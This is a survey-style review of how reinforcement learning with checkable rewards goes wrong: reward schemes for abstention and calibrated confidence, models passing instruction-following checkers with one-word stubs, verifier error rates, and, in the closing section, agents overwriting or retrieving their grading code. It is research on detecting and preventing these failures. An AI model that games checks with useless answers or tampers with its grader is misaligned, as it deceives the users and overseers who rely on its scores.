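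Padding can also distort evaluations. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five other methods on one base model, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method. With a couple of exceptions, none did significantly better than the base model. The reproduction of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training, and 36% of its biographies contained true claims irrelevant to the prompt. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

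### Whether "I don't know" should pass

Short questions usually have one right answer, and the standard test gives 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to students guessing on a hard exam, and argue that hallucinations persist partly because most evaluations work this way. They want to change how the main existing benchmarks are scored instead of adding new ones for hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA and MMLU-Pro among the widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

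Suppose a right answer earns c, a wrong one w, and "I don't know" u. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when

p > (u − w) / (c − w)

*TruthRL* (2025) uses rewards of 1, −1 and 0 for these three outcomes. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, uses 2, −1 and 1. The formula gives very different thresholds for the schemes in use:

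| Scheme | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual right/wrong test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues (2025), short questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

By this calculation, a model trained with Binary RAR should answer only when it is certain. In practice, the 8B model responded "I don't know" to 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Across all PopQA questions, the share of wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and the share of right answers fell by about two.

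The KL penalty explains why the model kept answering. Suppose that on an easy question the base model is right 90% of the time, wrong 8%, and says "I don't know" 2%. On a hard question, it is right 2% of the time, wrong 90%, and says "I don't know" 8%. If the test accepts "I don't know", the filtered model says it 2% of the time on the easy question and 80% on the hard one. If the test rejects "I don't know", the filtered model always gives the right answer. No network can do that for facts it hasn't learned, so in practice the model learns to guess.

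This depends on the base model already saying "I don't know" sometimes, as Qwen3 does. Whether a model says this can also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to admit ignorance. When they removed the instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model refuse too often. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL collapsed into refusals whenever they used its published learning rate or skipped the fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. Once every sampled answer is a refusal, all the rewards are equal, so they no longer push the model towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this kind of collapse as a caveat to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues. Refusing a whole request is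 also a poor way to handle a few doubtful claims. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its average result from 65.6 to 30.2.

A fixed set of rewards also determines how much risk the model should take. *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, from 1 if all the model's attempts fail to −1 if they all succeed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt, so a user can ask for more caution on a medical question than on a quiz question.

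### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can give its best answer and say how likely that answer is to be right, instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". Without special training, the model's wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones.

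*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state a confidence and adds a graded term to the right/wrong test. If v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

v − (q − v)²

The squared part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p · (1 − q)² − (1 − p) · q²

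If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when the model states confidence p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence gives an expected reward of −0.27, while stating 30% gives 0.09. With honest confidence the expected reward is p², so it is still highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. In the experiments, this reward substantially improved calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) while keeping accuracy high.

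This score has a clear advantage over a yes/no test because confidence is a matter of degree. The reward is also highest at the correct confidence, so raising q further doesn't help. But correctness must count for more than calibration, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* notes. If the Brier penalty counted three times as much as correctness, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.28. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would get a reward of 0.

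For long answers, *Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea to each step of the model's reasoning. It measures the share of supported claims in each step and uses a cutoff to label the step reliable or unreliable. It then fine-tunes the model to predict these labels and leave unreliable material out of its final answer. Cutoffs of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. Lower cutoffs let false claims through, and higher ones removed too much useful information. For Qwen3-8B, the share of supported claims rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while a measure of how much correct information the answers contained fell from 79.4% to 73.1%.

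## Answers that pass the test without doing the task

A yes/no test can give the right verdict on every text and still accept useless ones. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, a question that it answered well, with an average rating of 9.33 out of 10 from three judges. When the researchers added the requirement that the response include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the average rating fell to 2.00. The reply does contain five numbers, so a program that counts them is right to pass it, but the program doesn't check whether the reply answers the question.

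This is different from a verifier making a mistake. The verdict is correct, but the accepted set is much larger than the set of texts the user wanted. Someone who adds a constraint to a request wants both:

v_request(y) × v_constraint(y)

The program computes only the second factor.

Like other fakes, useless answers make up more of the filtered model's output when few real answers pass. To use invented figures, suppose 2% of the base model's texts are stubs of a few words, and 90% of those stubs pass. Stubs then make up 3.5% of the filtered model's texts if half of the full answers pass, and 65% if only 1% do. Stubs pass easily because many constraints set an upper limit or forbid something, and a one-word reply, for example, has no commas or repeated words.

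### IFEval, IFBench and IFTrain

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted a measure that was cheaper than human ratings and didn't depend on a judge's accuracy. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". They left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what counts as meeting them. The main measure is the share of prompts for which a response meets every checkable instruction, and GPT-4 scored 76.9% on it in 2023.

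By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with only two billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They built IFBench, which adds 58 new constraints to 300 prompts based on real user requests. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions. They checked the prompts by hand to avoid constraints that conflicted with the request. Leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

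They also released IFTrain, a set of 29 more training constraints with programs to check them. Their method adds one or more constraints to an ordinary prompt and rewards the model with a weighted sum of the checks it passes. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval, which has no such constraints, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

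In one of their examples, the task is to work out what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit. The answer must be at least 972 words long, include several keywords, use the word "interview" at least five times, and highlight at least six passages. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned the price. A model can meet minimum requirements by repeating itself, just as easily as it can stay under maximum limits by writing very little.

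### How much quality the models lose

Yoon and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and response quality on IFBench. Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts whose constraints the response meets. Response quality is a judge's rating, from 1 to 10, of how well the response answers the request apart from the constraint.

Among leading models, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models did well on the requests alone, but the best at meeting constraints lost the most quality when constraints were added. These models differ in many other ways, so the pattern doesn't show that training on checkers lowered quality. OLMo 3, an openly released model family, allows a closer comparison because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints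 and gave worse answers. But that training also covered other tasks, which may have contributed to the change.

They therefore ran the training themselves, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the fraction of checks passed, and β was 0.001. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning mode, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Across these five setups, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

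Meeting a constraint may require some loss of quality. A tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, for example, will be poor. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraint before training, so the constraint can't explain that loss. In one case, the model had to explain what a Python function does without using any word more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B met the limit with a clear explanation that the judge rated 7. After training, its whole answer was "config", which passed the check but which the judge rated 1.

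Where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points. It fell most under constraints on individual words, which the models had failed most often before training. This fits the stub calculation, in which stubs have a larger advantage when full answers pass less often.

The judge's instructions reward depth and creativity, so a correct but brief answer would also lose points. As a second check, on three benchmarks that grade responses against lists of separate criteria, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

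### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the answer. Then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so answers can be compared by

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraint, and the second measures how probable the answer would be if the user had made the request without it. Training on checkers rewards only the first term. The answer "config" does well on that term, but almost nobody would expect it as an explanation of a function.

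If the constraint is a yes/no test, the first factor is 1 or 0, and the formula gives the filtered model for the plain request, which is roughly what a user wants if the model answers plain requests well.

The KL penalty acts much like the missing term, since it keeps the model close to its earlier answers. But with Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to protect quality also prevented most of the learning. At β = 0.05, quality stayed at its starting value of 3.98, and constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

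Adding the second term to the reward directly isn't simple either. The total log-probability of an answer falls with every token, so it favours short texts. If "config" takes two tokens at −6 each, its total is −12, while a 60-token explanation at −0.8 per token has a total of −48. Sampling from the formula would still give mostly explanations, because there are so many possible ones, but a reward that ranks individual answers would prefer the stub. They therefore used the average per token:

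ℓ(y) = (1/T) · Σ log a(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens and a is the model before training. On this measure, the explanation scores −0.8 and the stub −6.

### Why likelihood needs a ceiling

The first fix gave any answer that passed at least one check a bonus of 0.1 · e^ℓ. This stopped the stubs but made the model repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is very easy to predict and so raises ℓ, the average log-probability per token. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens at −1.5 each, which gives a bonus of 0.022. If the model adds 600 tokens of repetition at −0.05 each, the average rises to −0.18 and the bonus to 0.083. In the experiment, the model's answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell even lower than with the checkers alone.

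Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a range of likelihoods instead. Before training, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. Both answers are then scored as replies to the plain request. The first score, ℓ₀, is the floor, and the second, ℓ₁, is the ceiling. During training, the reward is

- the fraction of checks passed, if ℓ is below the floor;
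- that fraction plus 0.1, if ℓ is between the floor and the ceiling and at least one check passes;
- 0, if ℓ is above the ceiling.

Suppose the floor is −2, the ceiling is −1, and there are three checks. If both pass all three, a full answer at −1.5 gets 1.1 and a stub at −5 gets 1.0. A repetitive text at −0.3 gets 0. But a full answer that passes only two checks gets 0.77, less than the stub. CALIF therefore prefers full answers mainly among texts that pass the same number of checks.

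Even a small bonus can have a large effect there, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
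| Checkers only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checkers and likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Maximising likelihood did harm, but requiring it to stay between two limits helped. With only the lower limit, answers grew longer and quality still fell. The upper limit comes from one sampled answer, so a good answer that is more predictable than the sample gets no credit. Estimating both limits from eight samples gave similar results, which suggests that this doesn't matter much on average.

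Across the five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, to 34.64%, and left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. The checkers alone raised constraint satisfaction by 18.0 points, but some of the extra gain probably came from answers like "config", which pass the test but are useless to users. On the three benchmarks with lists of criteria, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons.

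CALIF only keeps answers about as good as they were, because its standard is the model's own earlier behaviour. In two of the five settings, the experiments also tested a bonus from a separate 30-billion-parameter judge. The bonus gave better quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for Tülu 3) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89% against 29.78%). The quality comparison favoured the bonus, because the judge used the same instructions in training as the quality evaluation did. CALIF needs no judge, only one extra pass through a model that training already keeps in memory.

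### Putting the request into the reward

A more direct remedy is to state what the answer should contain and check that too. Goldstein and colleagues compared training on IFTrain with training on LIFT-Train, their own set of document-drafting tasks. For IFTrain, they set the reward to 1 if the answer met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. For LIFT-Train, they used their weighted sum, which includes a judge's yes/no verdicts on content.

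They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and, separately, on LIFT-Train. With IFTrain, the median answer to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered "China" and got the full reward. With LIFT-Train, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer with fewer than 30 words got a reward of at least 0.8.

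The tasks in LIFT-Train involve writing whole documents, so longer answers are expected. To test whether this explained the answer lengths, the researchers also trained on a version without outlines, with prompts written in the style of IFEval but with content requirements still in the reward. Answer lengths didn't collapse there either. However, the topics still differed from IFTrain's, and the researchers didn't train on the same prompts with the content requirements removed, which would have been the cleanest test.

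They write that a response which meets every formatting constraint without drafting a meaningful document "scores close to zero". Their formula appears to be more lenient. The part of the reward that counts for 90% covers checkable constraints as well as content. If a task has equal numbers of each, a stub with the right headings that meets all the checkable ones gets

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

A full document that covers all the content but misses half of the checkable constraints scores 0.775. The remedy works as long as a real attempt scores higher than the stub, even if the stub scores above zero. The content check also worked despite a lenient judge, which passed 45 of the 78 texts that human annotators had rejected.

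Training on LIFT-Train prevented the collapse but barely improved results on other benchmarks. The IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 27.8%, whereas training on IFTrain raised it to 43.0%. On *AdvancedIF*, the benchmark of He and colleagues, LIFT-Train raised the score by 0.9 points and IFTrain lowered it by 1.8. These differences are small, so the changes in length are better evidence than the benchmark results.

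Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept the reward strictly yes/no in *IFDECORATOR*. They added an intent check, in which a judge works out what the user wants and decides whether the response provides it. The response gets 1 only if it passes this check and meets every constraint. They measured hacking with trap prompts that invite known shortcuts. For example, when asked for a blog title in double angle brackets, a model might return the word "title" in brackets. The share of trap prompts on which the model took such a shortcut fell from 14.53% to 7.60% with the intent check. When programs alone supplied the reward, the share peaked at 65.74%, and a KL penalty didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on IFEval reached 90.0% without the intent check, higher than any of their results with it, so a model can score better on the benchmark while giving worse answers.

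Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model to adjust the reward for responses that pass at least some checks, adding 1 if the reward model scores the response above 7 and subtracting 0.5 otherwise. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.3 to 31.6, close to the 33.5 before training, but lowered IFBench accuracy from 44.6% to 30%. As with CALIF, protecting answer quality removed much of the measured gain in constraint satisfaction.

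### A perfect score for one sentence

The same problem can occur when the checks test content but miss some of what makes an answer good. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write synthetic abstracts of biology papers without exposing the private texts it had learned from. Each prompt specified eight properties, including the research area, the organism and the type of experiment. A second model read the abstract and identified the same eight properties, and the reward was the fraction that matched the prompt.

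One generated abstract scored 8 out of 8 with a single sentence. It said that the researchers had experimentally tested whether changes in the spatial memory of fruit flies preserved the plasticity of larval synapses. The word "experimentally" was enough to satisfy the field for type of experiment, and naming the fruit fly satisfied both the organism field and the requirement for animal replicates. The disease field required no disease, so mentioning none counted as a match. Real abstracts in this collection average around 300 tokens and report methods and results, which none of the eight fields required. As the reward rose during training, a measure of the generated texts' similarity to real ones fell sharply.

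Hu and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and added imitation as a second training objective. For each prompt, they generated nine abstracts with the model from before reinforcement learning and kept the one with the most matching fields. They then trained the model on the reward and on imitating these abstracts at the same time, reducing the weight on imitation as training went on. The resulting model matched about as many fields as one trained on the reward alone, and its texts stayed close to real ones. Like CALIF, this method uses the earlier model's writing as a standard for everything the checks leave out.

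### Coverage and the number of values

These experiments combine the individual checks in different ways.

| Training | How the checks combine | Is the request covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFTrain, Goldstein and colleagues | All or nothing | No | Median length fell from 114 words to 18 |
| Checkers only, Yoon and colleagues | Fraction passed | No | Quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 |
| Eight fields, Hu and colleagues | Fraction matched | In part | An abstract of one sentence got full marks |
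| Intent check, Guo and colleagues | All or nothing | Yes, by a judge | Shortcuts on trap prompts fell by about half |
| LIFT-Train, Goldstein and colleagues | Weighted sum | Yes, by a judge | Median length stayed above 389 words |

Models exploited both the all-or-nothing reward and the fractional one when the checks didn't cover the request. Adding the request to the checks helped with both an all-or-nothing reward and a weighted sum. The outcome therefore depended on whether a text could get full marks without doing the task, not on how many values the reward could take. The strictness of an all-or-nothing reward doesn't stop such texts, since "China" passed every check.

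The experiments in the first two rows come closest to a direct comparison because they used the same kinds of constraint but combined the results differently. They also used different base models, so we can't tell from them whether one form fails faster or more severely. How the checks are combined may still matter once they cover the request, as it did in the comparison by He and colleagues.

Texts also vary in how fully they cover the request. A longer list of requirements rules out more stubs, but a model can still satisfy the wording of each item and write a poor text. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that models trained on such lists learn to do this and also exploit the judge's biases. Its own method repairs defects in the list before training begins. Another approach it describes drops a random part of the list at every training step, so the model never trains on the same list twice.

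## Tests that give the wrong verdict

The program that passed the one-word answer "China" applied its test correctly, but the developer had chosen the wrong test. A mathematics verifier that checks whether an answer equals the reference answer is using the right test, but it gives the wrong verdict if it rejects "0.5" because the reference is "1/2". A content check would have stopped "China", but accepting "0.5" requires a better verifier.

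Even a formally verified proof can prove the wrong statement. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. One of those studies audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements, which can be proved without solving the intended problem.

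Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and are rarely wrong about whether it gives the expected outputs. But developers use them to decide whether the program is correct, so a buggy program that passes counts here as a verifier error.

### How each error changes what training rewards

A false pass is an incorrect text that the test accepts, and a false fail is a correct text that it rejects. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to easier problems and gets 200 right, then writes 1,000 answers to harder problems and gets 20 right.

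| Problems | Verifier | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Wrong share of rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | No errors | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Easier | Rejects 10% of right answers | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| Easier | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 200 | 80 | 29% |
| Harder | Rejects 10% of right answers | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Harder | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 20 | 98 | 83% |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the test accepts. False fails lower recall, and false passes lower precision. On hard problems, most of the rewarded answers can be wrong even if the rate of false passes is low, for the same reason that the bound of ε/A₁ gives little protection at low pass rates.

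The group-relative advantage shows the same imbalance. If two of eight answers are right and the verifier rejects one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −0.38. If the verifier instead accepts one wrong answer, that answer gets +1.29, the same as the two right ones. When six of the eight are right, the sizes swap, so a wrongly rejected answer gets −1.29 and a wrongly accepted one gets +0.38.

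### An audit of mathematics verifiers

Measuring these errors usually requires someone to label answers by hand. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by building answers whose correct verdict is known in advance. Xin took reference answers and rewrote them. Some rewrites keep the meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so a verifier that rejects one gives a false fail. Others change the meaning, for example by adding 1, so a verifier that accepts one gives a false pass. Using 43 kinds of rewriting and 4,990 reference answers, Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers.

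| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison after clean-up, from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Exact, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

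The last two rows show two settings of one library, which disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Much of the trouble came from a trailing full stop or line break, which is easy to fix, although earlier accounts blamed the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. All the failures of the verifier in the second row were crashes or other cases with no verdict. It never rejected an equivalent answer, but a training program would probably still count these failures as 0.

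That same verifier made a striking false pass. Its numeric step accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

The verifier allows a relative error of up to 0.0001, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000 but rejects 5,001 when the reference is 5,000, where the error is 0.0002. It accepted all 206 off-by-one answers whose reference was 10,000 or more, and none of the 1,081 with smaller references. The average acceptance rate of 16.0% therefore describes neither group. On a competition whose answers run from 0 to 999, the verifier would accept no off-by-one answers.

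The acceptance figures don't predict how many correct answers a real training run would lose, because models don't write all these variants equally often. Xin also scored each verifier only on the forms it claims to handle, so the test answers differ somewhat among the four verifiers. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin invented to cover rare forms, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

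### Error rates on answers that models write

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on mathematics answers and found precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

Language models used as verifiers tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false fails for one such verifier. A rule checker had no false passes and 10.4% false fails. But one reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Unit tests written by people also tend to accept too much. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated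 attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Of the tests that language models wrote for such repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier errs toward accepting or rejecting depends on what it checks and who built it.

The reference solution can also be wrong, as about 11% are in HumanEval, a coding benchmark. A test that accurately compares output with a wrong reference gives the wrong verdict.

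A test's error rate measured before training may not hold as the model changes. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a strong model's.

### Which errors harm training more

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier by

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

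In a simplified model of training, accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and collapses if J is negative. This prediction was checked by training Qwen2.5-3B, which started at about 12.8% accuracy, on Python problems with verdicts flipped at random.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
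| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At the same J of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false fails, and Rad and colleagues call false passes "especially dangerous". But by their own formula, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For equal J, this means false passes are worse when fewer than half of the answers are right, and above half, the order reverses. The model in this experiment always got well under half of its answers right.

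In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on an easier arithmetic task. OLMo 3 7B reached 93.5% with an exact checker, 87.4% when the checker accepted half of the wrong answers at random, and 80.0% when it rejected half of the right ones. The formula predicts this order for a model that is mostly right. Qwen3-1.7B instead did slightly worse when the checker accepted wrong answers (82.2%) than when it rejected right ones (84.1%).

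Systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the text that the model can learn, can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Qwen3-1.7B ended at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for exact checking. The model put "Certainly" in front of its ordinary working, but for "python" it learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as the output.

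Systematic false fails did far less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common format, the same model still reached 85.2%. When it rejected every answer in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues take all the starting model's answers that contain the trigger and average the advantages they would get from an exact checker. Three phrases for OLMo show how this works:

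| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases are about equally common, so an overall error rate would not distinguish them. The third is as strongly associated with wrong answers as the second, but it was rarer and the model dropped it.

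Numeric tolerances also cause systematic errors. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start. Egashira and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned model with a tolerance of 0.0001, the same as in Xin's audit. The model's accuracy stopped improving, and with looser tolerances it collapsed.

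Naturally occurring errors can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on ordinary, incomplete unit tests. False passes persisted but did not become more common, even though close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that the training reward was 8.4 points too high, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. But when they describe training against a yes/no judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

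### Where the studies disagree

Some titles in this literature contradict each other. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that Qwen3 8B lost less than a point on average when they reversed all the verdicts for a random 20% of groups, though their margin of error allows a loss of nearly three points. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage, so reversing a share p of groups leaves a fraction 1 − 2p of the signal on average. *Noisy Data Is Destructive* instead replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which lowered performance by up to 9.8 points. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict disappears once the kinds of error are separated, and the two designs support this.

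They list as unresolved whether a developer should aim for high precision or high J, and cite Plesner and colleagues in support of precision. The revised version of that paper says its data don't establish a general preference for precision. In its experiment with unequal error rates, swapping the two rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

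Rising benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. One of several competing explanations is that Qwen's training data already contained problems from the benchmark.

### Checkable constraints and judged ones

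Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, tested whether judged constraints, such as a polite tone, help a model learn to follow instructions. A program checks the constraints in 22.3% of their 22,000 training prompts, and Qwen3-32B judges the rest. They trained each of four models on the checkable prompts alone, the judged prompts alone, and the mixture. Every run used an all-or-nothing reward, so the number of possible reward values was the same throughout. The table gives the average over five benchmarks.

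| Model | Before training | Checkable only | Judged only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Training on checkable constraints gave better results than training on judged ones for all four models. Its average scores were about the same as those from training on a mixture of both, higher for two models and lower for two, with no gap above 0.6 points, although the abstract claims it was consistently better. Three of the five benchmarks contain only checkable constraints, which favours training on that kind alone. On CFBench, which also has judged constraints, the mixture did at least as well for every model. Still, judged prompts made up more than three quarters of the data and added almost nothing to the average score.

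Zeng and colleagues found that a model trained only on constraints judged by a language model earned rewards about 4% higher than one trained on constraints a program can check, but did about 2% worse on the benchmarks. They attribute this to the judge, Qwen3-32B, passing responses that broke a constraint. To measure these errors, they had three experts label responses to 200 prompts. On checkable constraints, the program caught 81.2% of the responses that broke one, and Qwen3-32B caught 30.6%. On judged constraints, Qwen3-32B caught 20.9%, or 54.7% when it considered one constraint at a time.

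They also trained on checkable constraints while setting a random share of rewards to 1, to separate the effect of precision from that of the kind of constraint. Shares up to 10% did no harm, but larger shares lowered performance. When false passes were as common as they estimated for the judge, this training did about as well on IFEval as training on judged constraints, so precision seems to explain the gap there. The paper's account of CFBench contradicts itself. The experiment is also limited because the added errors were random, while a judge's errors probably follow features that a model can learn.

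The improved recipe drops prompts that the model never satisfied in a trial run and allows at most one judged constraint per prompt. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 64.8. Most of the gain came from dropping the prompts, which alone raised the score to 62.7, so the gain is only weak evidence about the judge.

### When the model can reach the grader

So far, the model has been unable to read or change the verifier. The test can be written as v(y, s), where y is the text and s is everything else that affects the verdict, such as the test files, the reference answers and the grading program. The set of accepted texts is fixed only while s stays the same. A model that works as an agent, running commands and editing files, may be able to change s so that any text passes. If it can only read s, the accepted set doesn't change, but the model can find false passes much faster.

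Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of those six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. In another experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. OpenAI has reported that its agents retrieved private grading code in July 2026.

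A yes/no reward doesn't protect against a model that controls the grader, because the model can give itself full marks on any scale. The protection has to come from the system around the model. In one benchmark of tool-using agents, securing the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success, though the benchmark did not test this during training.

### Reducing the errors

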